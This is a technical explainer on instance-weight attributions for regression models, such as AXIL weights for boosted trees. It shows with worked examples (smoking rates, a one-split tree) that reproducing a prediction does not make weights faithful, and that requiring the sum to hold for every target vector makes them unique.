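# When weights on training examples explain a prediction, and when they only reproduce it

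## Writing a prediction as a weighted sum of training targets

A regression model predicts a number, such as the price of a house or next quarter's unemployment rate, using a rule learned from past cases. Each past case, or training example, has known facts (its features) and a known outcome (its training target). The target of the j-th example is written y_j. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the targets. The trained model then uses the features of a case to compute a prediction, written ŷ.

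For many models there is another way to write the same prediction, in which the features do not appear at all:

ŷ = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + … + w_N y_N

N is the number of training examples, and the instance weight w_j multiplies the target y_j. If a model prices a house at the average price of the five most similar houses already sold, each of those five has a weight of 1/5 and every other house has a weight of 0. In most models, nearly every example has a nonzero weight. In many, a weight can be negative, so a higher target for that example lowers the prediction.

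If the weighted sum equals the model's prediction, the weights have the property of reconstruction. People who publish such weights usually also offer them as a form of instance attribution, which is any method that scores training examples by their part in a particular prediction. They read a large weight as a sign that the example mattered.

Most work on explaining models scores features rather than training examples. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline, typically the average prediction, among the features. The scores sum to that difference, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls completeness. Each feature score is therefore in the units of the prediction, whereas an instance weight must be multiplied by its training target to give a contribution in those units.

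Whether an explanation in terms of predictors or training examples is easier to read depends largely on the shape of the data. In *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) argue for using examples in macroeconomics, where forecasters have many predictors and few past quarters. They argue that with 150 cross-correlated variables, the effect of changing one while holding the others fixed is nearly meaningless, even in a plain linear regression. Past quarters are fewer and come in order, and economists know what happened in them. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues concede that the approach does not help in some other settings, notably large data sets of people or firms at one moment, which have too many examples to look through and no natural order.

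### Brazil's smoking rate, by feature and by country

*AXIL* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) gives a small example that shows both kinds of explanation for one number. It uses a gradient boosting model with three decision trees to predict smoking prevalence in 29 countries. The model starts from the average target and adds the trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. Each tree sorts the countries into groups, called leaves, and outputs the average for each group. For Brazil, the model predicts 19.71.

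Geertsema and Lu first break Brazil's prediction down by feature, using SHAP. The 29 targets average 20.98, so if that average is the baseline, the feature scores must sum to −1.27. This kind of explanation shows how much each of Brazil's characteristics contributed to moving its prediction slightly below the average.

They then break down the same 19.71 by country. The weights, which they named AXIL (Additive eXplanations with Instance Loadings), come from the fitted trees. The table shows some of them next to an alternative set of weights that is unrelated to the trees.

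| Country | Training target | AXIL weight | Weight × target | Rival weight | Weight × target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 12.80 | 0.0816 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 13.10 | 0.0816 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Thailand | 22.10 | 0.0816 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| South Africa | 20.30 | 0.0816 | 1.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Congo | 12.80 | 0.0566 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 11.10 | 0.0398 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Myanmar | 44.10 | 0.0251 | 1.11 | 0.396 | 17.48 |
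| Nigeria | 3.70 | 0.0248 | 0.09 | 0.604 | 2.23 |
| 21 others together | | 0.526 | 11.77 | 0 | 0 |
| All 29 (rounded) | | 1.00 | 19.71 | 1.00 | 19.71 |

Brazil is one of the training examples, so its own recorded rate appears in the sum. It shares the top weight with Mexico, Thailand and South Africa, as happens when countries land in the same leaf in every tree. Thailand is among them despite having a much higher smoking rate than Brazil because the trees group countries by their features. An equal split among the 29 countries would give each a weight of 0.034. The top four each have a bit more than twice that, about a third of the total together, and the rest is spread thinly over the other 25. With only three trees, the model has stayed close to the plain average it started from, which helps explain both this spread and why it predicts 19.71 for Brazil, whose actual rate is 12.80.

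A country's contribution to the sum is its weight multiplied by its smoking rate. Myanmar has less than a third of Brazil's weight but contributes more (1.11 compared with 1.04) because its smoking rate is so much higher. Sorting the table by contribution therefore gives a different list of "important" countries than sorting it by weight.

Each weight is also the amount the prediction changes when that country's rate rises by one point, as long as the fitted structure (the trees' splits and the countries in each leaf) stays the same. If a new survey put Nigeria's rate 10 points higher, Brazil's prediction would rise by 0.0248 × 10, or about 0.25.

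The rival weights in the table give the same 19.71 from Nigeria and Myanmar alone, and they add up to one, as the real weights do. But they imply that the correction to Nigeria's figure would raise Brazil's prediction by 6 points, which is false of this model. Reproducing a prediction is therefore not enough to show that the weights reflect how the model works. In the first footnote of their January 2023 paper, Geertsema and Lu require the weights to come from the model's internal mechanism, because any number can be written as a weighted sum of two unequal targets. A 2026 revision of the paper adds a theorem that picks out a single set of weights.

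### Faithfulness and plausibility

The rival weights lack what research on explanation calls faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans. Other work had often conflated the two. In the model above, the "reasoning process" is only sorting and averaging, but the distinction still applies.

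An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of one that is plausible but unfaithful with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds, and nothing alerts the judge that it doesn't. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging, describes the opposite case. A flawed classifier uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background matches the tumor poorly but describes the classifier accurately.

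So asking people whether an explanation seems right does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people do better work with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

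Recent reviews still largely use these definitions. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes faithfulness as technical correctness and stresses that it need not correlate with plausibility. Two broad surveys of language models, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), make the same distinction.

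Usage varies somewhat, though, and the difference matters for instance weights. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical AI, uses the word fidelity instead and defines it as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. For a single prediction, the weights on Nigeria and Myanmar meet that standard perfectly. The definition makes more sense for the methods it was meant to cover, which fit a simple model to a complex one over a whole neighborhood of inputs, so that a match is at least hard to get by accident. A match is easy to get when the weights can be chosen freely for each prediction.

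*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which is that someone who has seen a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's output when the input is slightly changed. The paper is about language models explaining their own answers. The natural counterpart for instance weights is a change in the training targets, and the two columns of weights give different results for the same correction to Nigeria's figure, 0.25 and 6.

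Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as accurate representation of the model's behavior for a particular input. They show that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to choices that the general requirement leaves open and that differ between measures, including what an explanation should be taken to claim about the model. The measures they examine concern features and passages of text, so the result does not transfer directly to training examples, but the need to specify the claim probably does. "Nigeria has a weight of 0.0248" could be a claim about the sum, about what happens if Nigeria's figure changes, or about what happens if Nigeria is dropped and the model is retrained. Geertsema and Lu mean it as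 a claim about what happens if Nigeria's figure changes while the trees stay fixed.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly and every test is a proxy. This is less of a problem for boosted trees, so they are a good place to begin. Anyone with the fitted model can read every split and leaf.

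*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) measures the faithfulness of an example-based explanation by counting training examples. If a model uses n examples to make a prediction and the explanation shows m of them, the explanation is fully faithful when m equals n. As m shrinks, the explanation becomes less faithful but easier to understand. Brazil's prediction uses all 29 countries, so a chart of the top four would be easy to read but would leave out two thirds of the weight.

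### What people use the weights for

Economic forecasters have the clearest use for these weights because they already argue from historical analogy. In the policy brief *Explaining machine learning based forecasts through historical analogies*, Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel present the weights as a way for analysts to explain a forecast to policymakers. They name lack of transparency as a major obstacle to machine learning in central banks.

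The forecasts of US inflation for the third quarter of 2020 show how an analyst can use the weights. Inflation was 4.5%, but every model that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tried predicted less, some as low as −5%. The weights were heavily concentrated on the Great Recession, especially the last quarter of 2008, when oil prices had also collapsed. Some models also treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late-1970s inflation spike, which lowered their forecasts further. Removing those inferences brought the forecasts much closer to the actual figure. An analyst who saw the weights in time could have asked whether the pandemic was really a repeat of 2008 and discounted the forecast accordingly.

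*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) applies AXIL weights to a hybrid of boosted trees and linear terms. The model's unemployment forecast for the second quarter of 2009 was 0.98, and the outcome was 1.03. The four quarters just before have the most weight in that forecast, a combined 0.350, followed by the 1974–75 recession at 0.241. For housing starts in late 2022, when mortgage rates had roughly doubled in under a year, the weights are highest for the most recent quarters and 1981. They are negative around 1983, when housing rebounded, and close to zero for the crash of 2007–08.

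Goulet Coulombe calls that last gap economically sensible, since bad lending rather than expensive credit caused the crash. That may be right, but a large weight on 2007–08 would have been just as easy to defend, because that was the last time American housing collapsed. Economists can find a plausible historical story for almost any set of weights, so plausibility is weak evidence in this field. The better reason to take these weights seriously is that a known procedure calculates them from the fitted model.

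If the weights had been like those for Nigeria and Myanmar, the inflation analyst would have discounted the wrong quarter and left the real source of the error in place. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same failure in other settings, where a developer trying to fix a faulty prediction corrects the wrong thing, or a clinician relies on a diagnosis for reasons that played no part in it. Such mistakes can easily go unnoticed. Dembinsky and colleagues review research showing that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, and that they often do not examine the explanation closely.

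People can also act on training examples, which makes it more important to get the weights right. Su and colleagues want developers to use the examples to find and clean bad data. They also want people harmed by an automated decision to be able to contest it by identifying which training examples would have to be removed for the decision to change. If the weights are wrong, the developer re-checks records that were already correct, and the person contesting the decision gets examples removed without changing it.

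## Why reproducing the prediction is too easy a test

Finding the weights on Nigeria and Myanmar required no search, because 405 of the 406 possible pairs from the 29 countries reproduce Brazil's 19.71 with two weights that sum to one. The only pair that fails is Brazil and Congo, which have the same smoking rate, 12.80.

### One equation and N unknowns

Reconstruction is a single equation. The targets and the prediction in it are given numbers, so only the N weights are unknown. Suppose the last target isn't zero. Then the other N − 1 weights can be anything at all, because the last one can always make up the difference:

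w_N = (ŷ − w_1 y_1 − … − w_{N−1} y_{N−1}) / y_N

The solutions therefore form a set with N − 1 dimensions, one for each weight that can be chosen freely, which makes 28 for Brazil. An analyst who wants Germany to dominate the explanation can give it a weight of 0.9, choose the next 27 weights at random, and then set Vietnam's weight so that the total still reproduces the prediction.

Requiring the weights to sum to one, as they do in an average, adds a second equation. Unless all the targets are equal, this removes one free choice, leaving 27 for Brazil. Ruling out negative weights as well shrinks the set of solutions, but it removes no more free choices as long as the prediction lies strictly between the lowest and highest targets.

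### How few examples are enough

Geertsema and Lu dismiss trivial solutions in a footnote that refers to two unequal targets. Two unequal targets are always enough to reproduce the prediction, but the minimum number of targets depends on the constraints the weights must satisfy.

If the weights can be any numbers, a single training example with a nonzero target is enough to reproduce a prediction. Its weight is the prediction divided by its target, ŷ/y_j. For example, the United States has a target of 23.00, so a weight of 0.857 on it alone reproduces Brazil's prediction.

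If the weights must sum to one, a single example works only when its target happens to equal the prediction. Otherwise it takes two examples, a and b, with unequal targets. Since w_b = 1 − w_a, the equation becomes w_a y_a + (1 − w_a) y_b = ŷ, which gives

w_a = (ŷ − y_b) / (y_a − y_b)

For Myanmar and Nigeria, this is (19.71 − 3.70) / (44.10 − 3.70) = 0.396. For Brazil and Congo, the denominator is zero, and any weights on them that sum to one give 12.80.

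If the weights must also be non-negative, the prediction has to lie between the two targets. Ten of the 29 countries have rates below 19.71 and 19 have rates above it, so 190 pairs qualify. One such pair, Japan with a weight of 0.917 and the United Kingdom with 0.083, looks like a plausible explanation of smoking in Brazil. Mexico and the United Kingdom both have rates below 19.71, so reproducing the prediction from them requires extrapolation, with weights of −1.87 and 2.87. When a prediction is higher or lower than every training target, no set of non-negative weights that sum to one can reproduce it.

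The main theorem in the 2023 version of the paper is that any prediction from a gradient boosting regression is a linear combination of the training targets. As worded, this is true of 19.71 even if that number was chosen at random. The substance is in the proof, which builds particular coefficients tree by tree, starting from the fact that each leaf outputs an average.

### Four examples and a one-split tree

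A smaller model lets us compare the right weights with wrong ones. Four training examples have inputs x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and targets 10, 20, 30 and 40. A decision tree with one split puts the first two examples in one leaf and the last two in the other. At x = 3 it predicts 35, the average of 30 and 40. The weights that describe this calculation are (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2).

With four unknowns and one equation, those weights can move in three independent directions without changing the sum. One is (2, −1, 0, 0), since 2 × 10 − 20 = 0. The others are (3, 0, −1, 0) and (4, 0, 0, −1). Adding any multiple of any of these to the tree's weights still gives 35. Every row of the table also gives 35, apart from rounding.

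| How the weights arise | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Sum of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging in the tree's leaf | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One example only | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Two examples, summing to one | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two examples, summing to one, none negative | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Smallest norm | 0.117 | 0.233 | 0.350 | 0.467 | 1.167 |
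| Smallest norm, summing to one | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Smallest norm, summing to one, none negative | 0 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 | 1 |

The weights (−1.5, 2.5, 0, 0) are nonzero only for the two examples that the tree left out of the average, yet they pass the reconstruction test as well as the true weights do. The test is still useful for catching mistakes. If code meant to extract the tree's weights returns a sum of 33, the code has a bug.

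Anything calculated from the weights has the same problem. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues treat the weights behind a forecast as a portfolio of past data and summarize it with measures borrowed from finance, such as its concentration and the size of its "short position" (the negative weights). The tree's prediction has no short position, but the weights (−1.5, 2.5, 0, 0) reproduce that prediction and make it appear to have a large one.

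### Rules that pick one solution

When an equation has too many solutions, the usual remedy is to prefer one kind. Sparse weights are easy to read, weights with a small norm avoid extreme values, and non-negative weights look like an ordinary average. These are reasonable preferences about what an explanation should look like, but they don't use any information about the tree.

The sparsest solution often isn't even unique. In the four-example problem, each example can produce 35 by itself, so there are four equally sparse solutions. A common substitute is to minimize the sum of the absolute weights. Here that gives a single solution, (0, 0, 0, 0.875), which puts all the weight on the example with the largest target. In the smoking data, it would explain Brazil's prediction by Myanmar alone. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the substitute can't distinguish between solutions,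 because the sum of the absolute weights is always one.

Three of the solutions that satisfy those two requirements use only two examples, and one of them is the tree's own, (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). The tree's own uses two only because the leaf happens to hold two examples. The boosted trees give all 29 countries a nonzero weight in Brazil's prediction, so a search for the shortest list of examples would never find the right one.

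The smallest-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, is w = ŷy / (y·y), where y·y is the sum of the squared targets. In the four-example problem y·y is 3000, so the weights are 35y/3000. Any part of w at right angles to y makes w longer and adds nothing to the weighted sum, so the shortest solution has no such part. Its weights are therefore proportional to the targets, whatever the features are. Applied to Brazil, the formula gives Myanmar a weight of 0.056 and Brazil itself 0.016, because more people smoke in Myanmar. The fitted trees rank Brazil above Myanmar.

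Choosing the weights with the smallest norm is a reasonable default, since it adds nothing that the equation doesn't require. It would be a sensible guess for someone who had only the targets and the prediction, but someone who also has the fitted tree can look up which examples share a leaf instead of guessing.

Requiring weights to be non-negative seems natural, but it can hide a risk in how a model forecasts. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that weights from a random forest, which averages many trees, can never be negative, because they are averages of averages. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, can produce negative weights. In the simplest case, with one training example and no penalty, a new case whose features are the exact opposite of that example's gives the example a weight of −1, so the forecast is the old outcome with its sign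 reversed. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues warn that this is risky because it assumes that good and bad shocks have equal and opposite effects. An analyst who allowed only non-negative weights would not see that risk, and would have missed the negative weight on the late 1970s that lowered some of the inflation forecasts for 2020.

A straight line fitted by least squares to the same four examples predicts 40 at x = 4, with implied weights of (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7). If the weights are required to be non-negative and sum to one, only (0, 0, 0, 1) reproduces the prediction, because 40 is the highest target. The requirement leaves a single set of weights, but all four are wrong.

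Even the rule that weights sum to one holds only for particular methods. Geertsema and Lu prove it for their boosted trees, which start from the average target. If the same procedure started from zero and added a tenth of each tree's output, its weights would sum to only 0.65 after ten trees. In economics, an estimate of a treatment's effect is often a weighted sum of people's outcomes, and many economists want the weights to sum to one among treated people and to minus one among the untreated. Knaus (2024), in *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes*, derives the weights for causal forests, a popular machine-learning method for such estimates, and finds that in standard implementations the two totals cancel out but are not one and minus one. Requiring those totals in advance would therefore have described a different estimator.

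The failures all occur because a rule that takes only the targets and the prediction as inputs must give the same answer for any two models that make the same prediction. Suppose a random forest has two trees, both trained on random samples of the data that left out the example at x = 3. One tree splits at 2.5, so a new case at x = 3 falls in a leaf with only the fourth example, and the tree predicts 40. The other splits at 1.5, so its leaf contains the second and fourth examples, and it predicts 30. The forest averages the two and predicts 35, the same as the one-split tree. The forest's weights are (0, 0.25, 0, 0.75).

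So one row of the table describes the forest correctly but not the tree. Any rule that uses only the four targets and the number 35, however sensible, is wrong about at least one of the two models.

### Several outputs at once

A harder test is to make one set of weights reproduce several numbers. If a model has m outputs, each training example has m targets, and the example's weight multiplies all of them, so the weights must satisfy m equations instead of one. If the equations are independent, N − m of the N weights can still be chosen freely, or N − m − 1 if the weights must also sum to one.

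Suppose the four examples have a second target, with values 0, 10, 2 and 0. The tree now predicts 35 for the first output and 1 for the second, the average of 2 and 0. This rules out the weights (0, 0.25, 0, 0.75), which give 2.5 for the second output. It doesn't rule out (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.8):

- First output: 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 35
- Second output: 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 1

These weights are non-negative and sum to one, but the example at x = 3, which supplies half of the tree's actual average, has a weight of zero.

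Carathéodory's theorem (1911) limits how much harder the test becomes when the weights must reproduce more outputs. If a point in m-dimensional space is a weighted average of some set of points, it is also a weighted average of at most m + 1 of them. Here each point is one training example's list of m targets, so if non-negative weights that sum to one reproduce all m outputs, such weights also exist on at most m + 1 examples. When such weights exist for a single output, two examples are enough, as in the two-target formula. A model with ten outputs requires at most eleven, even if it was trained on a million examples.

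The proof removes examples one at a time. Take the weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.65), which also reproduce both outputs. Four weights are positive but only three equations constrain them, one for each output and one for the sum, so some nonzero shift in the weights preserves all three. Here, (0.1, 0.1, −0.5, 0.3) is such a shift. Adding half of it brings the third weight to zero and gives (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.8). Subtracting half of it brings the first two weights to zero and gives the tree's own weights, (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). The same step works whenever more than m + 1 weights are positive. The shift's entries sum to zero, so some are negative, and adding enough of the shift brings some weight to zero before any turns negative.

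A neural network offers many more numbers to match than its outputs. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, introduce a method called SimplEx that uses the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network calculates its output. The user picks a set of reference examples, the corpus. SimplEx then looks for non-negative weights, summing to one, whose mixture of the corpus examples' hidden layers comes as close as possible to the hidden layer of the case in question. Because the final step of the network is linear, an exact match there also reproduces the output as a mixture of the network's outputs for the corpus examples. (These are the network's own outputs, rather than training targets.)

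An explanation can fail this test. If the corpus contains no suitable examples, the mixture stays some distance from the real hidden layer, and Crabbé and colleagues use that distance to flag cases the corpus can't explain. A match on a few hundred numbers is also much better evidence of a real resemblance than a match on one.

Matching the hidden layer still doesn't always determine the weights, as Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge with a small example. Suppose the third corpus example's hidden layer is exactly halfway between those of the first two. A case that is 75% the first and 25% the second is then equally well described as half the first and half the third. The weights are guaranteed to be unique if no example's hidden layer is a combination of the others' with coefficients that sum to one. But a corpus can meet that condition only if it has at most one more example than the hidden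 layer has numbers, so with a 50-number layer the guarantee can't hold for more than 51 examples. SimplEx can also limit an explanation to a chosen number of examples by penalizing all but the largest weights. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the user chooses the limit, so it doesn't indicate how many examples the network drew on.

A unique answer also doesn't have to concern training data. The corpus can be any set of examples, and Crabbé and colleagues suggest that a doctor might use patients they know. The weights then describe which of those patients the network represents similarly to the new patient, even if none of them affected its training.

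### A whole matrix of weights

Explaining every prediction in a data set at once does not remove the slack. The weights then form a matrix K with one row per prediction, and reconstruction becomes Ky = ŷ, where y is the list of targets and ŷ is the list of predictions. For N training examples, this gives N equations in N² unknowns. Each row appears in only one equation, so each still has N − 1 free choices.

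The one-split tree predicts 15, 15, 35 and 35 for its four training examples. A matrix with 1.5, 0.75, 1.167 and 0.875 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else reproduces all four predictions, but it implies that each prediction depends only on that example's own target. For the 29 countries in the smoking data, reproducing the predictions leaves 812 of the matrix's 841 entries free. Adding true facts about the matrix removes few of these free choices. Geertsema and Lu prove that when every tree trains on all the data, each column of their matrix sums to one, as each row does. Imposing both conditions still leaves 756 free choices.

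This affects how Knaus states the requirements for deriving weights. Many of the estimators in that paper first predict outcomes from background characteristics. Knaus requires a unique matrix S for which SY = Ŷ, where Y lists the observed outcomes and Ŷ the predicted ones, and adds that the results need only that such a matrix exists. For one observed Y, existence is trivial, because the matrix ŶY′/(Y′Y), whose rows are the smallest-norm weights, satisfies the equation unless every outcome is zero. With more than one observation, other matrices satisfy it too, so S can't be unique.

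Knaus also concludes that the requirement excludes some prediction methods, including the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero), logistic regression and many neural networks. Read literally, the requirement excludes none of them, because their predictions are also lists of numbers, which the same formula reproduces.

Replacing one matrix with another that fits the same outcomes generally changes the weights but not the estimate. Sometimes, though, the weights stay the same too. In ordinary regression, Knaus's formula for the treatment effect includes a matrix that removes from the outcomes whatever the background characteristics predict. Knaus notes in a footnote that the identity matrix, which leaves the outcomes unchanged, would work as well. Both matrices give the same final weights because another part of the formula already removes what the background characteristics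 predict.

Knaus's derived weights avoid the problem because the matrices come from the estimation procedures. For a regression, the matrix is the standard one calculated from the background characteristics, and for a forest it comes from the fitted trees. The written condition does not restrict how the matrix behaves for outcomes other than the ones observed.

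## The condition that makes the weights unique

Changing one target is enough to distinguish the one-split tree's own weights from the others that reproduce its prediction. Suppose the target at x = 3 is corrected from 30 to 34. The leaf there now averages 34 and 40, so the tree predicts 37. The weights (−1.5, 2.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0, 0.75) are both zero on that example, so they still give 35. The smallest-norm weights have 0.35 on it and give 36.4. Of the seven sets of weights that reproduced 35, only the tree's own, (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), give 37.

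One changed target isn't enough to make the weights unique, though. The weights (2, 0, 1/2, 0) also give 35 before the correction and 37 after it, yet they assign zero to the example at x = 4, which supplies half of the tree's average.

### Every target vector, with the splits fixed

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Geertsema and Lu require ŷ = Ky to hold for every target vector, meaning any list of N targets, observed or not. The fitted structure stays fixed, so each example remains in its leaf and the model recalculates only its averages. They prove that exactly one matrix K meets this condition.

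At most one set of weights can reproduce a prediction for every target vector. Suppose two sets, w and v, both do. For the target vector with a 1 in position j and zeros everywhere else (a basis vector), the weighted sum is w_j under the first set and v_j under the second. Both must equal the model's prediction for that vector, so w_j = v_j. Since j can be any position, the two sets are identical.

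The condition also gives a way to calculate the weights. With its split kept at 2.5 and the targets set to (1, 0, 0, 0), the one-split tree predicts 0 at x = 3. With (0, 1, 0, 0) it also predicts 0, and with (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1) it predicts 1/2. These four predictions are the weights, although there are much faster ways to calculate them for a large model.

If the sum holds for every target vector, then raising y_j by an amount δ must raise the prediction by w_j δ, because no other term changes. The weight is therefore a derivative:

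w_j = ∂ŷ/∂y_j, with the fitted structure fixed

The relationship is linear, so this is exact for changes of any size. That is why we can use Nigeria's weight of 0.0248 to predict what happens for Brazil if Nigeria's figure changes.

The theorem also states that such weights exist, which is harder to prove than uniqueness. Geertsema and Lu show it by checking that every step of boosting keeps the prediction a weighted sum of the targets. Other procedures may not have such weights. Suppose each leaf of the one-split tree output the larger of its two targets instead of their average. It would predict 40 at x = 3, and the weights (0, 0, 0, 1) would reproduce that. But the basis vectors give predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the only possible instance weights are (0, 0, 1, 1), which give 70 for the original targets. This model therefore has no instance weights. Because some models fail the condition,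 we learn something about a model when it meets the condition, which we did not from plain reconstruction.

### How many target vectors are enough

Checking every target vector is impossible, but checking N of them is enough if none is a linear combination of the others. For the one-split tree, four checks are enough.

| Target vector | Tree's prediction at x = 3 | What the check adds | Free choices left |
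| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 20, 30, 40) | 35 | The original equation | 3 |
| (10, 20, 34, 40) | 37 | w_3 = 1/2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | The weights sum to one | 1 |
| (0, 10, 2, 0) | 1 | w_2 = 0, and so w_1 = 0 and w_4 = 1/2 | 0 |

If d is the difference between the true weights and another set of weights that has passed every check so far, then d·y = 0 for every target vector y checked. Each new independent vector therefore removes one dimension from the space of possible differences. After M independent vectors, that space has N − M dimensions, so when M reaches N, d must be zero.

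A target vector that is a linear combination of earlier ones doesn't rule out any more sets of weights. For example, doubling all four original targets raises the tree's prediction to 70, but every other set of weights that matched the original prediction also gives 70, even the one that puts a weight of 3.5 on the first example and zero on the rest. Rescaling the targets therefore can't show which set of weights is the tree's.

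The third and fourth rows of the table restate familiar requirements. For a model whose weights sum to one, requiring that sum is the same as checking a target vector in which every target is 1. Requiring one set of weights to reproduce several outputs is the same as checking one extra target vector per output, so ten outputs do little to determine a million weights.

Working out the weights from scratch takes N checks, but a single check on a random target vector will almost certainly detect wrong weights, provided that whoever proposed them committed to them before seeing the vector. The target vectors on which wrong weights agree with the model form a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and a vector drawn from, say, a normal distribution will almost certainly fall outside it.

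Knaus uses an invented target vector to show a property of treatment-effect estimators that real outcomes would hide. In data on American retirement savings plans, Knaus replaced each person's outcome with 2 if the person was treated and 1 if not, so the true effect was exactly one for everybody. Only one of ten standard implementations estimated an effect of exactly one in all 100 resampled data sets. Causal forests and the related instrumental forests gave estimates that varied from person to person, between 0.93 and 1.01. The forests could choose new splits for the invented outcomes, so this tests whole procedures rather than one fixed set of weights.

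### When the splits can change

That freedom matters a great deal for trees. If y_3 falls from 30 to 12 and the other targets keep their original values, a tree with its split still at 2.5 averages 12 and 40 and predicts 26 at x = 3, as the weights do. But a tree refitted to these targets would split at 3.5, because that lowers the total squared error from 442 to 56. It groups the first three examples together and predicts their average, 14, so its weights at x = 3 are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

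"The fitted structure" could also have included the leaf averages, as it does in a saved tree that is now used only to make predictions. Then changing the training targets has no effect on the predictions.

| What stays fixed | Prediction if y_3 = 34 | Prediction if y_3 = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The split and the leaf averages | 35 | 35 |
| The split only | 37 | 26 |
| Nothing | 37 | 14 |

All three rows are true of the same tree. They answer different questions, and the weights answer the one in the middle row.

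For some methods, the last two rows would be identical. A least-squares line fitted to the same four examples predicts 30 at x = 3, with weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). If y_3 falls to 12, those weights give 24.6, and so does a refitted line. As Hoaglin and Welsch (1978) explain in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, the matrix that turns targets into fitted values depends only on the features, so changing y_j doesn't change its leverage on a fitted value.

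In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) use this condition to classify smoothers, which are methods that predict with weighted sums of targets. In a linear smoother, such as least-squares regression or nearest-neighbor averaging, the weights would be the same whatever the targets had been. In an adaptive smoother, the weights depend on the targets. Trees are usually adaptive because the targets determine the splits, even though a fitted tree's prediction is still a weighted sum of targets. The exception is a tree whose splits are chosen at random, without using the targets.

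The equation ŷ = Ky has the same form for linear smoothers and trees, but K describes the whole training procedure only for a linear smoother. For a tree, it describes the last step, after the search for splits is over. Curth and colleagues warn that the standard formulas for the variance of predictions and the influence of individual observations therefore don't carry over directly to trees.

The size of the gap depends on how far the targets move. Small changes to y_3 don't alter the best split, so the refitted prediction also has a derivative of 1/2 at the original targets. Geertsema and Lu call the table of such derivatives, taken through the whole training procedure, the target-response Jacobian. In this example the fixed-split weights and the Jacobian agree until y_3 drops to about 26.6. The split then moves to 3.5, and the refitted prediction jumps from 33.3 to 18.9. The derivatives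 at the original targets don't reveal this jump, even though y_3 has to fall by only 3.4 to cause it.

*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) gives a way to measure how much such jumps matter. A method's degrees of freedom are, roughly, the number of parameters it effectively uses. Formally, they are the sum of the covariances between each target and its own fitted value, divided by the noise variance. For a linear smoother, this equals the sum of each example's weight in its own prediction, which in ordinary regression is the number of coefficients.

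Tibshirani simulated a regression that searches ten candidate variables for the best subset. When the search chose slightly fewer than three variables on average, the method used about nine degrees of freedom. Instance weights derived with the chosen variables fixed would have own-weights that sum to a little under three. The other six or so degrees of freedom come from the search, and Tibshirani calls them search degrees of freedom. By this measure, the fixed-structure weights would miss about two thirds of the predictions' dependence on their own targets.

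A simpler case shows where the missing part goes. Tibshirani considers 100 targets that are pure noise with a variance of one, each with its own variable. At one setting, the best-subset method predicts the target itself if its absolute value is at least 1, and zero otherwise. The fixed-structure weight on each target is then 1 or 0, and on average about 32 of them are 1. The search adds nearly 50 more degrees of freedom. All of these extra degrees of freedom come from the jump in the prediction at the threshold, where a target of 0.99 gives a prediction of 0 and a target of 1.01 gives 1.01.

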